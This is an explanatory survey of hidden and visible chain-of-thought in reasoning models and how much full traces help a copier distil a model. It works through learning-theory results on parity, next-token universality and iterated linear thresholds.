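# Hidden and visible chain of thought, and how far reasoning models can be learned by imitation

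## Reasoning traces, imitation and what a copier can see

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Models solve hard problems more often when they write these steps. Because the steps are text, anyone who can read enough of them can train another model on them. Partly for this reason, most companies that sell access to reasoning models hide the traces, as OpenAI has done since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Some developers show them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in 2025.

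The protection gained by hiding a model's reasoning steps depends on how much a copier would gain from seeing them. Theorists have studied this question by proving results about idealised learners, while other researchers have trained models with and without the steps and compared the results.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token should come next. A program around the model adds that token to the end of the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in, and repeats. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) write the model as a function *f* that maps any finite string *x* to a single symbol *f*(*x*). Each round appends *f*(*x*) to *x*. The *T* symbols added over *T* rounds are the trace, and the last of them is the answer. Commercial models pick each token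 at random from a weighted list of candidates, and their answers are usually longer than one token, but they use the same loop.

The loop matters because of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In each round, the input passes upward through a fixed number of layers. A result computed near the top can return to the bottom for further work only if the model writes it down as a token, which every layer can then use in the next round. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough series of steps that depend on one another has to pass through the written text at some point, and it describes the trace as working memory.

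The idea of having a model write out intermediate steps is older than reasoning models. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" and found large improvements on tasks such as long addition and working out what a computer program does. A standard transformer that answers at once provably cannot solve some surprisingly simple problems, such as checking whether two points in a network are connected. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that intermediate tokens extend what a transformer can compute, and that how much depends on the number of tokens it may write.

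A small experiment shows a model using its written steps as memory. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply. Without written steps, it began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With steps, it was nearly perfect. Removing the words from the steps and leaving only numbers and symbols made the text unreadable but barely reduced accuracy. The researchers then replaced intermediate numbers with wrong ones. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the model used the planted value in its calculation and wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451. This did not always work. When the multiplier was 1, the model tended to copy the other number and ignore the planted carry.

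Larger models also depend on their traces, at least on tasks that need many steps in order. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes tests on a problem like following a few cups through a long series of swaps. The performance of open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, dropped to the baseline when the experimenters removed the chain of thought.

A reasoning trace can be incomplete because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, a model can do some of its reasoning inside its layers without writing it down. A copier who reads the trace gets only the part of the computation that the model wrote out.

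### One problem in three forms

A model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both, might produce the following.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Try factors. 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. 1071 is odd. Its digits add up to 9, so 9 divides it: 1071 = 9 × 119 = 9 × 7 × 17. They share 3 and 7, so 21. Check by dividing with remainders. 1071 − 2 × 462 = 157. No, 924 + 157 is 1081. So 147. 462 − 3 × 147 = 21. 147 = 7 × 21, nothing left. 21 both ways. |
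| Summary | Used Euclid's algorithm; the remainders were 147, 21 and 0. |
| Answer | 21 |

The summary omits the factoring, the slip with 157, the step where the slip was caught and the decision to check the result by a second method. This hardly matters on a problem this small, since anyone who knows Euclid's algorithm can reconstruct the steps. But real traces are longer. OpenAI tells its customers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and a one-paragraph summary can include little of that.

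Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Thinking*, uses the same problem as a worked example, and the model's summary there lists the three divisions. No setting returns the raw trace. A separate model writes the summary, which is off by default on Anthropic's recent models. The response also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software can send back to continue the conversation, but only Anthropic's servers can decrypt it. OpenAI also provides a summary on request and withholds the raw text, but it charges for every hidden token and reports how many there were. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" of the model's raw thoughts. A copier of a closed model therefore usually has the prompt it sent, the answer, perhaps a summary, and an idea of how long the trace was.

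### Learning from a teacher and learning from a check

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones that keep most of the ability. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, where someone trains on a teacher's outputs against the owner's terms and often hides it. The training can be identical in both cases.

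The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The copier sends the teacher many prompts, saves what comes back, and trains an existing model to predict each saved token from the ones before it. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's text *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, the training lowers the sum

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − … − log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token. A token that the student already expected contributes almost nothing. One that it thought unlikely contributes a lot and changes the student more.

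When the student trains on the full trace, the loss has a term for every step. The student can practise getting from "462 − 3 × 147" to "21", which takes one subtraction. If it sees only the answer, it has to get from 1071 and 462 directly to 21, because the training text leaves out the steps in between.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes two weaknesses of imitation. The student practises only in situations that the teacher gets into, so when it makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it faces a situation it hasn't practised. In a long trace, one error can then lead to another. The student may also pick up the teacher's style and confidence without the accuracy.

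Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids the first of these problems because the student writes its own attempts, so nobody has to supply a trace. A check compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. But each attempt teaches the student little. A student that answers 7 to the problem above learns that 7 is wrong, but not whether it overlooked the factor 3 or made a subtraction error. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, and a student that never reaches a right answer has no successful attempts to learn from. Thinking Machines compares RL to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won, and fine-tuning on a teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach.

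On-policy distillation, the subject of that post, is one of the methods in between. The student writes an attempt and the teacher grades every token. This requires the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which is easy to get from a model with downloadable weights. Someone copying a closed model is more likely to have only its answers, but they can still use those in RL to check the student's attempts.

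### What the copier is after

Copying a model can mean several things, and a hidden trace may not hinder them all equally. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of copy for ordinary classifiers, such as programs that label images, which write no steps. A high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones, while a high-accuracy copy gives correct answers, whatever the original did. If the original gets 90 out of 100 questions right, a perfectly faithful copy repeats its ten mistakes and a perfectly accurate one corrects them. Someone looking for inputs that fool the original will prefer the faithful copy, because inputs that fool the copy are more likely to fool the original too. Someone who wants a good model without paying to develop it will prefer the accurate one.

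With reasoning models, a copier may also aim to reproduce the way the teacher works. Answers alone are not enough for this, because a copier could match all of them with a different method. Factoring and Euclid's algorithm both give 21, for example, and they find the same greatest common divisor for every other pair of numbers too. Jagielski and colleagues make a similar point about the inside of a network. In a common type of network, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so a copier cannot tell the two versions apart by querying them. A copier who wants the teacher's habits, such as trying a second method or noticing that 157 cannot be right, has to find text that shows them.

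The third aim is a general gain in ability, which shows up on problems that neither the copier nor the teacher has seen. The Frontier Model Forum lists only targets of this kind: mathematical and scientific reasoning, writing and running code over long tasks, interpreting images, and general problem-solving. The student may end up reasoning quite differently from the teacher, but that doesn't matter to a copier with this aim. So a copier could reproduce a model's abilities even if the provider kept its method secret.

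### Too few examples, or too much computing

A learner can fail because it has too few examples, or because it has enough but would take too long to work out what they imply. Learning theory treats these as separate problems.

Sample complexity measures the first. It is the smallest number of random examples that guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. The definition puts no limit on computing time, so a learner that tries every candidate rule can have low sample complexity even if the search takes too long to be practical.

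Sudoku shows the difference between having enough data to determine an answer and finding that answer. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ ways to fill in a standard nine-by-nine grid, and 17 well-chosen clues can rule out all but one. A computer can then find the solution in a fraction of a second. On larger grids, the possibilities multiply so fast that known methods can take longer than anyone could wait, even when the clues allow only one solution. Checking a finished grid is still quick. The solution printed at the back of the book adds no information to the clues, but it saves the reader the work of finding it.

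Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, constructed a learning problem that behaves much like this. Each function the learner might have to learn is based on a logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no unknowns. A useful example shows the whole puzzle and one small piece of its solution, in coded form. One such example is enough in principle, because the learner can read off the puzzle and solve it by trying everything, but this takes exponential time. With a number of examples proportional to *n*, the learner can put the solution together from the pieces with almost no further computation. With too small a fraction of those examples, it again needs exponential time, under a standard assumption about how hard such puzzles are.

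The assumption is typical of the field. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey, uses "possible-but-hard" for the region where the data suffice but no fast method is known. It notes that the hardness is the difficult part to establish, since there may be a fast method that nobody has found yet.

A copier needs examples from the teacher and computing power. The provider can charge for the examples, limit them or notice an unusual number of requests, but it can't see the computing, which happens on the copier's own machines. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) measures the copier's use of examples by both the total number of requests to the teacher and the number of distinct prompts the copier has available, because asking the same question ten times uses ten requests but covers only one problem.

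A visible trace could reduce either requirement, though the saving in computing is less obvious. In classical information theory, processing data by a fixed rule never adds information, and a trace is the product of processing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this result assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a secret seed into a long string of digits. Anyone with the seed can easily reproduce the string, but the digits look random to a fast algorithm without it. What an observer can learn from data therefore depends on how much the observer can compute, and a trace gives the student the results of computation that the teacher has already done.

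### The question for a copier

Hanneke and colleagues compare learning with and without reasoning traces to learning mathematics from a master. One pupil sees only the finished proofs, while another also sees the false starts, test cases and abandoned approaches. In the formal version, one learner trains on pairs of prompt and final answer, and the other on prompts with the entire trace, whose last symbol is the answer. Both must then predict the final answer to a new prompt without being given any steps, so any difference in their performance comes from the training material.

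A visible trace might reduce the number of examples a copier needs, the amount of computing, or both, by amounts that depend on the task. The copier may also be able to get the same benefit another way. It could collect traces from a different model that shows them, have a model write a plausible trace to fit the teacher's answer and summary, or let the student find its own steps by RL. The idealised learner has none of these options. A real copier also starts with a student already trained on a great deal of worked arithmetic, and that student may need far less help than a learner that starts from nothing.

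## Parity: a function that is easy to learn from steps and hard from answers

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In the learning problem, only some positions count, and the learner does not know which. Say there are five bits and the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4. The input 01010 has 0, 1 and 1 in those positions, which makes two ones, so the answer is 0 whatever the other two bits are. The learner sees random inputs with their answers and then has to predict the answers for new inputs.

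Anyone who knows the secret positions can compute the answer immediately, and so can a small network with the right weights. The hard part is finding the positions. Parity therefore shows that written steps can help a model learn a function even when it doesn't need them to compute the answer.

### Ten secret bits among a hundred

Suppose there are 100 bits and 10 of them are secret. There are about 17.3 trillion possible subsets of 10 bits. On a random input, a wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 44 examples, about one wrong subset should remain, and after 54, the chance that any remains is about one in a thousand. A learner with unlimited computing time could try every subset on those examples and find the secret.

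It would be more practical to find the secret positions one at a time, but the answers don't help a learner do this. If position 7 is secret, half of the inputs with a 1 there have the answer 1, and so do half of the inputs with a 0 there. Knowing nine of the ten secret bits doesn't help, because the tenth is equally likely to flip the answer or not. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, a guess at the subset has zero correlation with the answer unless it is exactly right, so a guess with nine correct positions and one wrong does no better than a guess with all ten wrong.

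This is a serious problem for neural networks, which learn by small improvements. At each update, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each weight would raise or lower the average error on a batch of examples. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved a limit on how much the gradient depends on the secret. If the target is one of *N* mutually uncorrelated functions, such as parities, the gradient's variance across the possible targets is at most *G*²/*N*, where *G* measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 17.3 trillion targets, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically no more than a four-millionth of *G*. Averaging over a million random examples leaves a sampling error of roughly a thousandth of *G*, which is thousands of times larger.

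The bound applies to networks of any design. In an experiment with random subsets, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a network large enough to represent every parity function, but it did no better than guessing on inputs of about 30 bits.

Networks can learn smaller cases. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on up to 30 bits with up to four secret ones, and all of them could find the secret bits. Accuracy usually stayed at chance for most of the run and then jumped. But the number of updates needed grew roughly like the number of bits raised to a multiple of the number of secret bits, so finding ten secret bits among a hundred would take far too many updates to be practical.

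### What the running parities reveal

A teacher that shows its work writes the first secret bit, then the parity of the first two secret bits, then of the first three, and so on until the tenth token, which is the answer. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses traces of this form. After the first token, the secret bit added at each step is 1 if the new token differs from the previous one and 0 if they are the same. The learner can therefore work out the value of one secret bit at each step, and only has to find the input position that matches this value in every example.

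Here is the search for the second secret bit in a smaller problem, with eight bits and secret positions 3, 4 and 7.

| Input | Trace | Value of the second secret bit | Positions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 7 |
| 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 4, 7 |
| 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 4 |

With 100 bits there are 100 candidates at each of the ten steps, and each example again rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate survives at any step is below one in a thousand. The whole search takes about 20,000 comparisons. Nearly all of the trace's benefit is in computation, because it cuts the number of candidates from 17 trillion to a thousand. The number of examples needed falls only modestly, from about 54 to 20.

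The search relies on the teacher taking the secret bits in the same order every time. If the order varies, the second step reveals a different bit in each example. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), a four-layer transformer learned parity in fewer training iterations when all traces used the same order than when each used a random order.

### An algorithm that needs only the answers

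Parity is easy for some algorithms to learn. Let *s*₁ be 1 if position 1 is secret and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other positions. The answer for an input *x* is then whether *s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + … + *s*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀ is odd or even. Each example gives one equation in the same 100 unknowns. Slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to solve for all of them by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, state that this takes a number of examples proportional to the number of bits and a number of steps proportional to the cube of that number, which is about a million here.

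Elimination works because it combines individual examples. Gradient training usually works with an average over many examples, and that average contains almost no information about the secret. Elimination also fails if a few of the teacher's answers are wrong, because adding equations together spreads the errors until the result is useless. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that with even slight noise, every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows about as fast as the number of subsets.

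The small signal does not prove that learning parity is impossible, even for gradient training. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from gradients on individual inputs. But this requires a specially prepared network, and nobody trains language models that way. Parity therefore shows a gap between learning from steps and learning from answers for ordinary networks trained by gradients. Under cryptographic assumptions, other functions are hard for every efficient algorithm to learn from answers.

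### One exclusive-or, and then any program

The running parities break a hard problem into easy ones. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) applies this idea to an extreme case, a learner so simple that it can't compute the parity of even two bits in one step.

The learner is a linear predictor. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The parity of two bits, also called exclusive-or, is 1 for the inputs 01 and 10 and 0 for 00 and 11. The predictor gets 01 and 10 right only if each weight alone reaches the threshold, and it gets 00 right only if the threshold is above zero. But then the two weights together exceed the threshold, so the predictor wrongly outputs 1 for 11.

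One extra token solves the problem. The predictor first writes *z* = 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 2, and *z* = 0 otherwise. It then writes 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*z* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input 11, *z* is 1 and the second total is 0, so the answer is 0. Each total is linear, but the predictor rounds the first one to 0 or 1 before using it in the second, which adds the nonlinearity that a single linear step lacks.

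Malach proves that the same method works for any circuit built from threshold gates, with one token for each gate. Any program can be turned into such a circuit, whose size grows only polynomially with the program's running time. Each trace contains the inputs and correct output of every gate, so learning the whole program becomes *T* separate problems of fitting a linear predictor, where *T* is the trace length. Fast methods exist for these problems. If each predictor is wrong on at most a fraction ε/*T* of inputs, the complete chain is wrong on at most a fraction ε. So for every efficiently computable function, there is a set of traces from which a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it.

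The theorem shows that suitable traces exist, but someone who already has the program still has to write them, in steps small enough for the student. The running parities from the 100-bit example would be too coarse for a linear predictor, because getting from one to the next takes an exclusive-or. Someone copying a teacher's traces cannot choose the size of the steps, though a large transformer can take much bigger steps than a linear predictor.

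Malach also tested a somewhat stronger network on multiplying two four-digit numbers. It had 775 million parameters but no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look up earlier tokens selectively. The traces spelled out all sixteen products of single digits and their sum. The network got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, the same as a fine-tuned transformer with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model from 2023, got 5.3% right.

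### The price of a shorter trace

Traces that record every gate can be very long. Malach therefore introduces length complexity, the smallest number of tokens a given kind of predictor must generate to compute every function in a family. It is a third resource needed for learning, alongside examples and computing time.

For linear predictors, the length complexity of parity grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits. One way to do this is to count the ones among the secret bits and write the count in binary, starting with the most significant digit. With ten secret bits, this takes four tokens. The predictor first checks whether the count is at least 8, then whether what is left is at least 4, then 2, then 1. A count of seven gives 0, 1, 1, 1, and the last digit is the parity. Unlike the parity itself, the first token is correlated with each secret bit, because a 1 in a secret position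 makes a count of 8 or more more likely.

Stronger predictors can sometimes use shorter traces, but they may be harder to train. Malach considers predictors that can compute the parity of up to *k* earlier tokens in a single step. They need a number of tokens proportional to the number of bits divided by *k*. The table applies this to the parity of all 100 bits, for a learner that isn't told that the parity includes every bit.

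| Bits combined in each step | Tokens in the trace | Possible choices at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 4,950 |
| 5 | 25 | 75 million |
| 10 | 11 | 17 trillion |

The number of examples needed for each step also rises, but only about in proportion to *k*, while the computation needed for gradient training rises exponentially. A trace that omits nine steps in ten can therefore be almost as hard to learn from as no trace, at least for parity and for a student that has no other way to work out the missing steps.

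### Proofs for real network designs

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) had already proved that a neural network can learn parity from intermediate steps. The task is to compute the parity of a secret half of the bits. The trace gives the parity of each pair of bits in that half, then of each group of four, and so on up a tree. The learner is a recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. The proof assumes that the network is very wide and that only the weights that update the memory are trained. The number of examples and training updates needed then grows polynomially with the number of bits. The same proof covers any function computable in polynomial time, if the trace shows the output of every gate in a circuit that computes it.

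During training, the network is always given the correct earlier steps, which is called teacher forcing. When it answers a new question, it has to rely on the steps it generated itself. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps. For ten steps with an error rate of 0.1% each, that is at most 1%. So the compounding errors that Thinking Machines warns about are manageable if the student learns every step very accurately, but a trace of ten thousand tokens would need far lower error rates for the same guarantee.

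A standard transformer learned parity easily from traces, but without them it failed at 32 bits even after more than two million updates.

Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer trained with teacher forcing learns any parity from a tree of pairwise steps in a single, very large gradient update. The number of examples has to grow slightly faster than the square of the number of bits. Several simplifications make this possible. The number of secret bits is a power of two, and attention depends only on the positions of tokens. The last part of the network is a fixed function chosen to turn the average of two bits into their parity, so the network only has to learn which positions to attend to.

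They then removed teacher forcing, so the network built on its own steps during training. With an added filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones are informative, the network learns in log₂ *k* updates for *k* secret bits. Training still compares each step with the correct one, so the learner needs the traces with or without teacher forcing. For learning from answers alone, they prove that any method using slightly inaccurate gradients needs many more updates, but the proof allows the errors to be as unhelpful as possible, unlike ordinary rounding errors. In experiments with 64 bits, 32 of them secret, the network trained on answers did no better than guessing, while the network trained with teacher forcing solved the problem.

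Wen and colleagues dropped the unhelpful inaccuracies and limited the learner's memory instead. They also used a simplified one-layer transformer and assumed that the secret bits are a small share of the input, which shrinks slowly as the input gets longer. Among a million bits, for example, at most a few dozen could be secret. When trained on traces of running parities, the transformer needs a number of examples that grows almost linearly with the input length. When trained on answers alone, it needs a number that grows exponentially with the number of secret bits, as long as the network is small and training goes through the data only a fixed number of times. They also prove that the same small network can represent the parity function without writing any steps, so the difficulty lies in finding the right weights through training.

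With traces, the trained network's attention settles on one secret position at each step, much like the search in the table above. On 100-bit inputs, a standard one-layer transformer trained with traces learned the function for every number of secret bits tested, from 20 to 100. Without traces, it failed to learn the function within its budget of ten million examples, even with only four secret bits.

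A copier without traces can sometimes make up for them with more computing, by training repeatedly on the same data. For 20 bits with six secret ones, Wen and colleagues trained transformers for 1,000 passes over the same 10,000 examples, and nearly all of them learned parity from answers alone. With traces, five passes were enough. Learning without traces therefore took up to 200 times as many passes in this small case, and the theory suggests that the factor grows quickly with the number of secret bits.

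A student may also benefit from traces even if it ends up not writing them itself. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified one-layer transformer provably learns a secret parity from traces and then learns to give the answer in a single step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with log₂ *k* layers. Training on answers alone could not teach the model to do this.

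### When only a few examples show the steps

All of these proofs assume that every training example includes a complete and correct trace. Ordinary text doesn't meet this assumption, and a copier might obtain only a few traces among many bare answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied such mixtures. The task was to compute the parity of all the input bits, a rule the model had to discover for itself. A fraction *p* of the examples showed every running parity, and the rest showed only the answer.

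With 50 bits and *p* at 75%, a transformer soon learned to write out the steps and was always right. With *p* at 25%, it wrote a single token and was right half of the time, even after more than ten million examples. The transformer's behavior changed when *p* was about one third.

The model learns the long examples quickly but predicts the answers in the short ones no better than chance. The first token of a long example is always the first input bit. In a short example, the first token is the answer, which matches the first input bit half of the time. In the training data, the text therefore continues after the first input bit in a fraction *p* of all examples and stops there in a fraction (1 − *p*)/2. If the model always chooses the likelier option, it stops whenever *p* is below one third and gives the first input bit as its answer, even though it has learned the whole calculation.

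This knowledge shows up when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. With *p* at 25%, it writes out the steps in a quarter of its attempts and gets those right. It guesses in the other three quarters and gets half of those right, so its overall accuracy is 62.5%.

If RL keeps only the correct attempts, it keeps all of the long ones and half of the short ones, so the odds of a long attempt double in each round. Starting from 25%, one round raises the share of long attempts to 40%, which is past the threshold. Passing it from 1% takes six rounds. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance level to 100% after very little RL, and the responses grew from one token to 50.

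Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a linear next-token predictor of the kind that Malach studied, with extra inputs that let it compute an exclusive-or in one step. The proof allows the share of examples with steps to shrink as the inputs get longer, but not exponentially fast. It uses a reward that checks the steps as well as the answer. A copier with only the teacher's answers couldn't check the steps, but in the transformer experiments checking the final answer was usually enough.

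The researchers then trained small transformers to multiply. For five-digit numbers, when a quarter of the training examples showed the steps, accuracy was close to zero before RL and rose rapidly once RL began. For seven-digit numbers, when a tenth of the examples showed the steps, the model never learned the long calculation from them, so RL had no such calculations to reinforce.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with steps in only 5% of the examples. After fine-tuning alone, it was less accurate than a model trained with steps in every example, but a short period of RL closed the gap. Accuracy then kept rising, and its solutions stopped resembling those in the training set. The researchers think it was drawing on text from its original training at Meta.

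## Iterated linear thresholds: tractable with the trace, intractable without it

Gaussian elimination can learn parity from answers alone, so parity can't be used to show that hiding a trace would stop every efficient learner. Showing this requires functions that a simple algorithm can learn from traces but no efficient algorithm can learn from answers alone. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) found such functions using a weighted vote to choose the next token, which is one of the simplest possible rules.

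The setting Joshi and colleagues study is also closer to a real language model than Malach's. They require their teacher to use the same weights for every token it writes, as a transformer does, while Malach's linear predictor could have different weights at every step.

### One rule applied T times

The teacher applies a fixed next-token rule *f* to a prompt *x* for *T* rounds, and the last token of the resulting trace is the answer, *F*(*x*).

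The learner knows *T* and a family of candidate rules, but not which rule the teacher uses. It receives *m* prompts drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Each prompt comes with all *T* tokens in learning from traces, but with only *F*(*x*) in answers-only learning.

In both cases, the learner outputs a predictor *h* of the answer to a new prompt. The family is learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, there is a number of examples *m* that keeps the error of *h* at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule in the family and every distribution of prompts. Learning is efficient if the computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the prompts, the size of the rule, *T*, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

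The learner must do well whichever candidate the teacher uses and whatever the prompts are about, except for a small chance that it draws unhelpful examples. The predictor may reach the answer by any method, including one that writes no steps.

### A weighted vote on the last few bits

In the simplest case, the tokens are bits and the rule is a linear predictor like Malach's. It computes a weighted sum of the last *d* bits, adds a constant in place of the threshold, and writes 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Applying this rule repeatedly gives an iterated linear threshold.

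In an example with *d* = 3, the constant is 1 and the weights are −1, −1 and −2, from the oldest bit to the newest. If the prompt is a 1 followed by two bits *x*₁ and *x*₂, two steps of this rule compute their exclusive-or, which a single linear threshold cannot compute.

| Prompt | First token | Last three bits after that | Second token (the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 − 1 = 0, so 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 − 2 = −1, so 0 |
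| 1 0 1 | 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, so 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 − 1 = 0, so 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 − 1 = 0, so 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −3, so 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so 0 |

The first generated token is 1 only when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 0. The 1 at the start of the prompt lowers the weighted sum at the first step. By the second step, that 1 is four places back, outside the range the weights cover, so the same weights can compute a different function.

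Suppose a learner has to find the weights, *p*, *q* and *r*, and the constant, *k*. The trace 0, 1 for the prompt 1 0 1 implies that *p* + *r* + *k* is below zero and that *q* + *k* is at least zero. Each visible token gives one such linear inequality, so the four traces give eight. Finding values that satisfy them all is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. A thousand traces of 20 tokens with *d* = 100 would give 20,000 inequalities in 101 unknowns, which a laptop can routinely solve. The solution may not match the teacher's weights exactly, but it reproduces every token in the training data. With enough examples, it will also reproduce the whole trace, including the answer, for most new prompts.

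Joshi and colleagues prove that learning from traces is also efficient for other families of rules, if the family isn't too rich and a fast method exists for fitting a rule to examples of a string and its next token. A trace of *T* tokens can serve as *T* such examples.

Without the trace, the learner doesn't know which inequalities hold. The answer to the prompt 1 0 1 is 1, but the hidden first token could be 0 or 1. If it was 0, the two inequalities above hold. If it was 1, then *p* + *r* + *k* and *q* + *r* + *k* are both at least zero. Each of the four prompts has one hidden bit, so there are 16 combinations, each with its own linear program. Only the true combination has a solution, so the answers contain enough information to recover the hidden tokens, but the learner has to search for them.

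The search quickly becomes too large. If *T* is 20, each example hides 19 bits, which have 524,288 possible values. Ten examples allow about 10⁵⁷ combinations. The learner could try voting rules instead of strings, but this only works for very small *d*, because there are 104 rules on three bits and about 144 quadrillion on nine. Checking any one rule is easy in either case, since the learner only has to run it for 20 steps and compare the answers.

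As parity showed, though, a huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard.

### The hardness proof

Joshi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn iterated linear thresholds from answers alone in time polynomial in *d*, *T* and the length of the prompts. This holds even if the learner only has to beat random guessing by a fixed margin and may output any predictor. The proof assumes that threshold circuits with some constant number of layers are hard to learn. A threshold circuit is a network of weighted votes, called gates, in which each gate can use the input bits and the results of earlier gates.

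The evidence for this assumption comes from cryptography. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An outsider can therefore encrypt random bits to produce any number of examples pairing an encrypted message with its content. If an algorithm could learn the decryption function from these examples, it could decrypt other people's messages without the key. So if the encryption is secure and a small circuit can do the decryption, such circuits must be hard to learn. Joshi and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, which derived the hardness of learning threshold circuits from problems such as inverting the RSA encryption function.

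Joshi and colleagues extend this hardness to iterated thresholds by showing that a single voting rule can simulate a whole circuit, writing out the gates' results one after another. Every gate needs its own weights, but the rule has only one set. Each time it writes a token, all earlier bits move one place further back and get different weights. If the gates' results were written consecutively, the weight for the bit three places back would connect gate 2 to gate 5, but also gate 3 to gate 6.

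The solution is to separate the results with long runs of zeros, so that the unwanted weights fall on zeros and add nothing. The rule has to write these zeros at the right times, so the prompt starts with a 1, followed by many zeros and then the circuit's input. The initial 1 works as a clock because a different weight applies to it at each step. When the rule should write a zero, that weight is a large negative number that overrides everything else. When a gate's result is due, the weight is zero and the gate's own weighted sum determines the output.

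With this construction, a fast answers-only learner for iterated thresholds could also learn circuits. One would convert each of the circuit's inputs to the padded format and give it to the learner with the circuit's output. Since circuits are hard to learn, no such learner can exist.

The runs of zeros get longer with every layer. For a circuit with 100 inputs, 50 gates and five layers, the bound on the length of the trace is about 38 billion tokens. The length is still polynomial when the number of layers is fixed, so the proof works, but only for shallow circuits. Joshi and colleagues left open whether a shorter construction exists.

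Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, found one. It relies on Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which every pair is a different distance apart. The numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7 form such a set, with distances of 1 through 6. With this spacing, each weight connects only one pair of gates, so the gates no longer interfere. The length of the trace grows with the square of the number of gates, however many layers there are. For the 50-gate circuit, that means a small multiple of 2,500 tokens.

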